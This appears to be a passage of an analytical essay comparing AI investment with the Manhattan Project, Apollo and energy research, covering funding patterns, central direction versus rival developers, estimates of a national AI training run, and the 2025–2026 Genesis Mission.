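The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research, and found that funding for all three rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. The Manhattan Project's spending dropped by a third in 1945 because its main plants were finished. AI investment also differs from these programs in having no comparable point of completion, and Goldman Sachs expects its share of national output to keep rising through 2028.

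The Army put speed ahead of cost until Japan was defeated. AI companies also spend freely for speed, but they set limits. Microsoft could slow its processor purchases if demand weakened, and the partners at Abilene have already cancelled an expansion.

### Threat, goal and customer

Besides money, the Congressional Research Service compared the three programs on whether they responded to a threat, how clear their goal was and who would use the result. Its 2009 report was about energy, but the same questions apply to AI.

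The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and Apollo because the Soviet Union led in space. The threat behind federal energy research was mostly economic. President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", yet spending on that research never exceeded 0.1% of GDP. Alarm from political leaders is therefore weak evidence that a crash program is under way. AI companies mainly face the threat of losing to one another, as Anthropic has told its investors. Officials in Washington talk more about losing to China, but they control little of the money invested in AI.

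The Manhattan Project had one clear goal, a working atomic bomb, and the test in New Mexico showed that it had succeeded. A moon landing is just as easy to recognize. The goal usually proposed for AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, describes as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. People could disagree for years about whether a given model meets that description. The hyperscalers also want the same machines for other purposes, such as renting them out and choosing which advertisements people see.

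The government was the only customer for the bomb and the moon rockets, while new energy technology had to compete in a market. The Congressional Research Service considers this a fundamental difference. The federal Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. AI also depends on its market. If customers stopped paying, developers would lose revenue that funds their research, and hyperscalers would lose their main reason to build.

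AI resembles energy research on the last two points and falls in between on the first. The big difference is that private investors are paying for AI, and they are spending many times the share of GDP that energy research ever received.

### One director or several rivals

The Manhattan Project had a single chain of command. According to a wartime report published by the National Security Archive, a meeting on 23 September 1942 put a small Military Policy Committee in charge of every phase of the work, from developing the bomb to planning its use, with Groves as its executive. Norris describes the project as a huge industrial effort that the Army ran in great secrecy and finished quickly "through unorthodox means".

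At least five American developers are building AI, with no central authority directing them. They duplicate one another's work, as the Army's uranium plants did, but their duplication protects less against failure. The Army paid for methods that could fail for different reasons, so a fault in Y-12's magnets would not affect K-25's membranes. The AI developers mostly train the same broad kind of model on similar chips. If that approach stopped improving, it would probably stop for all of them.

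A single director can also combine methods. In 1945 the Army had K-25 send partly enriched uranium to Y-12 for finishing because that was faster. OpenAI can't send a partly trained model to Google to finish, and each company keeps most of its experiments secret from the others. But rivalry protects against one leader's bad judgment. If Groves had backed the wrong plan, no one else in the country could have tried another, whereas an AI developer that makes a mistake loses ground to competitors that avoided it.

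### What a state program could add

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national AI project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of the run behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They assumed that the government would start the project, and that the project would pool the private sector's computing and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or NASA at its peak.

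They reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from money:

operations = spending × share for hardware × operations per second per dollar × utilization × seconds

They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. An H100 chip delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. The chips would run for 100 days at 40% utilization, using a less precise number format that doubles their speed. This gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

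In the second calculation, Berg and Ho extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and find that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. They put the resulting run at 3 × 10²⁹ operations, but using the utilization and number format from their first calculation lowers the total to about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure.

They did not expect electricity to be the main obstacle. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, and developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to speed up the equipment or take power from nearby plants.

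The power estimate now looks too low. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, while Berg and Ho's figures require 3.6 million per gigawatt. At the 40% annual efficiency improvement they assumed, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2027. This check is rough because OpenAI's power and chip figures may not cover exactly the same equipment. But 15 gigawatts is more than all the gas capacity they counted on, so a single site of that size would be much harder to supply than they thought.

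Berg and Ho acknowledge other limits. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but also cut off its supply of chips. Developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and more money can't eliminate all of that time. A sudden government order for so many chips would drive up their price.

Since then, AI investment has reached more than twice the yearly rate that Berg and Ho assumed, without government funding. The number of chips needed also seems attainable, because about 16 million H100 equivalents were already operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

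AI developers have not pooled their chips. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing. That roughly matches the figures for December 2025, when the five American developers together had 3.5 times as much computing as OpenAI. Developers also divide their own chips among many uses. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, OpenAI's entire capacity at that date could have completed a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary, for Grok 4, took only 5 × 10²⁶. A state program would therefore add little money to what companies already spend, but it could put most of the chips to work on one model and give that work priority over other users of chips and power.

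### Government programs that invoke the bomb

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest defense priority and the modern counterpart of AAA. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry, called the commission's evidence for a race to AGI "threadbare".

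Congress has not created that program. The closest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). Members of the administration also compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

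The Genesis Mission has a different purpose from the one the commission proposed. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In February the department named 26 science and technology challenges for the mission, the University of Washington reports. By October it had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). This is a reasonable way to support science, but it spreads the money widely instead of concentrating it on one goal.

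The sums are also small. Federal agencies had pledged more than $5 billion by July (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The table lists the parts that officials have itemized. Most of the figures come from *The Week of July 27, 2026* (AIP, 2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, and the October awards come from *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

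| Source of money | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, first research awards | Over $250 million | Announced in July 2026 |
| Energy Department, further large awards | $159 million | Announced in October 2026 |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Estimate for the next few years |
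| Companies and other partners | Over $800 million | Partly in goods and services |

The federal items add up to about $2 billion, and the partners' contributions include $40 million from Google in AI usage and cloud credits. The largest award in July was $60 million over three years. Even if agencies spent the full $5 billion in one year, it would be 0.016% of GDP, less than a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. Private companies invest $5 billion in AI in the United States in about three days.

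The bomb project also started small, at 0.01% of GDP in 1942, but the Army's spending on it grew 21-fold the following year. The Defense Department plans a steep increase for 2027, but nothing in the government's plans so far suggests growth of that kind for the Genesis Mission. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports that Darío Gil, the official in charge of the mission, has complained of a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing. A House committee has proposed $60 million for two new supercomputers, AIP reports, which is less than companies invest in AI in an hour.

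It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Gil disputes reports that the Energy Department is diverting other research funds to the mission. The president's 2027 budget would cut the department's Office of Science by 15%, although the House committee proposed a 1% increase instead. The president's budget would also cut the National Science Foundation from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a reduction about as large as the total that agencies have pledged to Genesis.

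### Beyond a crash program, or a boom?

Some would argue that AI investment has gone beyond a crash program. It takes about four times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak, and it has grown for four years without a pause, in peacetime. The companies don't need priority ratings because they can outbid almost anyone, and they don't need a general in charge because they all keep investing for fear of losing to each other. Alphabet now spends more on capital equipment than its business brings in. On this view, a government needs a crash program when private investors won't pay for the work, and private investors are willing to pay for AI.

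The argument is persuasive about resources but weaker about purpose. At most a third of AI investment goes toward more capable models, and that spending may be no larger a share of GDP than the bomb's was. Also, unlike the Army, whose priority didn't depend on investors, AI developers get priority by paying more, and they lose it if they can't raise more money.

AI investment as a whole can be explained as a commercial boom. Customers already pay Anthropic and OpenAI tens of billions of dollars a year, and investors hope to profit, as they did when they funded the railroads and the telecom networks. Those booms were also large, fast and wasteful, with several companies building competing lines and the weaker ones failing.

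But that description fits the hyperscalers better than the developers. OpenAI put more than half of its spending into research last year and is still using up cash quickly. An ordinary business would struggle to justify this spending on current sales. It makes sense only if the developers expect a much more capable system and believe that arriving second would be very damaging, much as the Manhattan Project's leaders reasoned about Germany.

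AI investment is probably best described as a commercial boom that pays for several rival crash programs, none of which has the legal priority that the bomb had. The boom and the programs would respond differently if demand for AI fell. The hyperscalers would cut their orders, while the developers would want to continue their research but would soon run short of money. The Manhattan Project had no sales to lose, and its funding depended on the president and a few members of Congress who wanted the bomb before the war ended.
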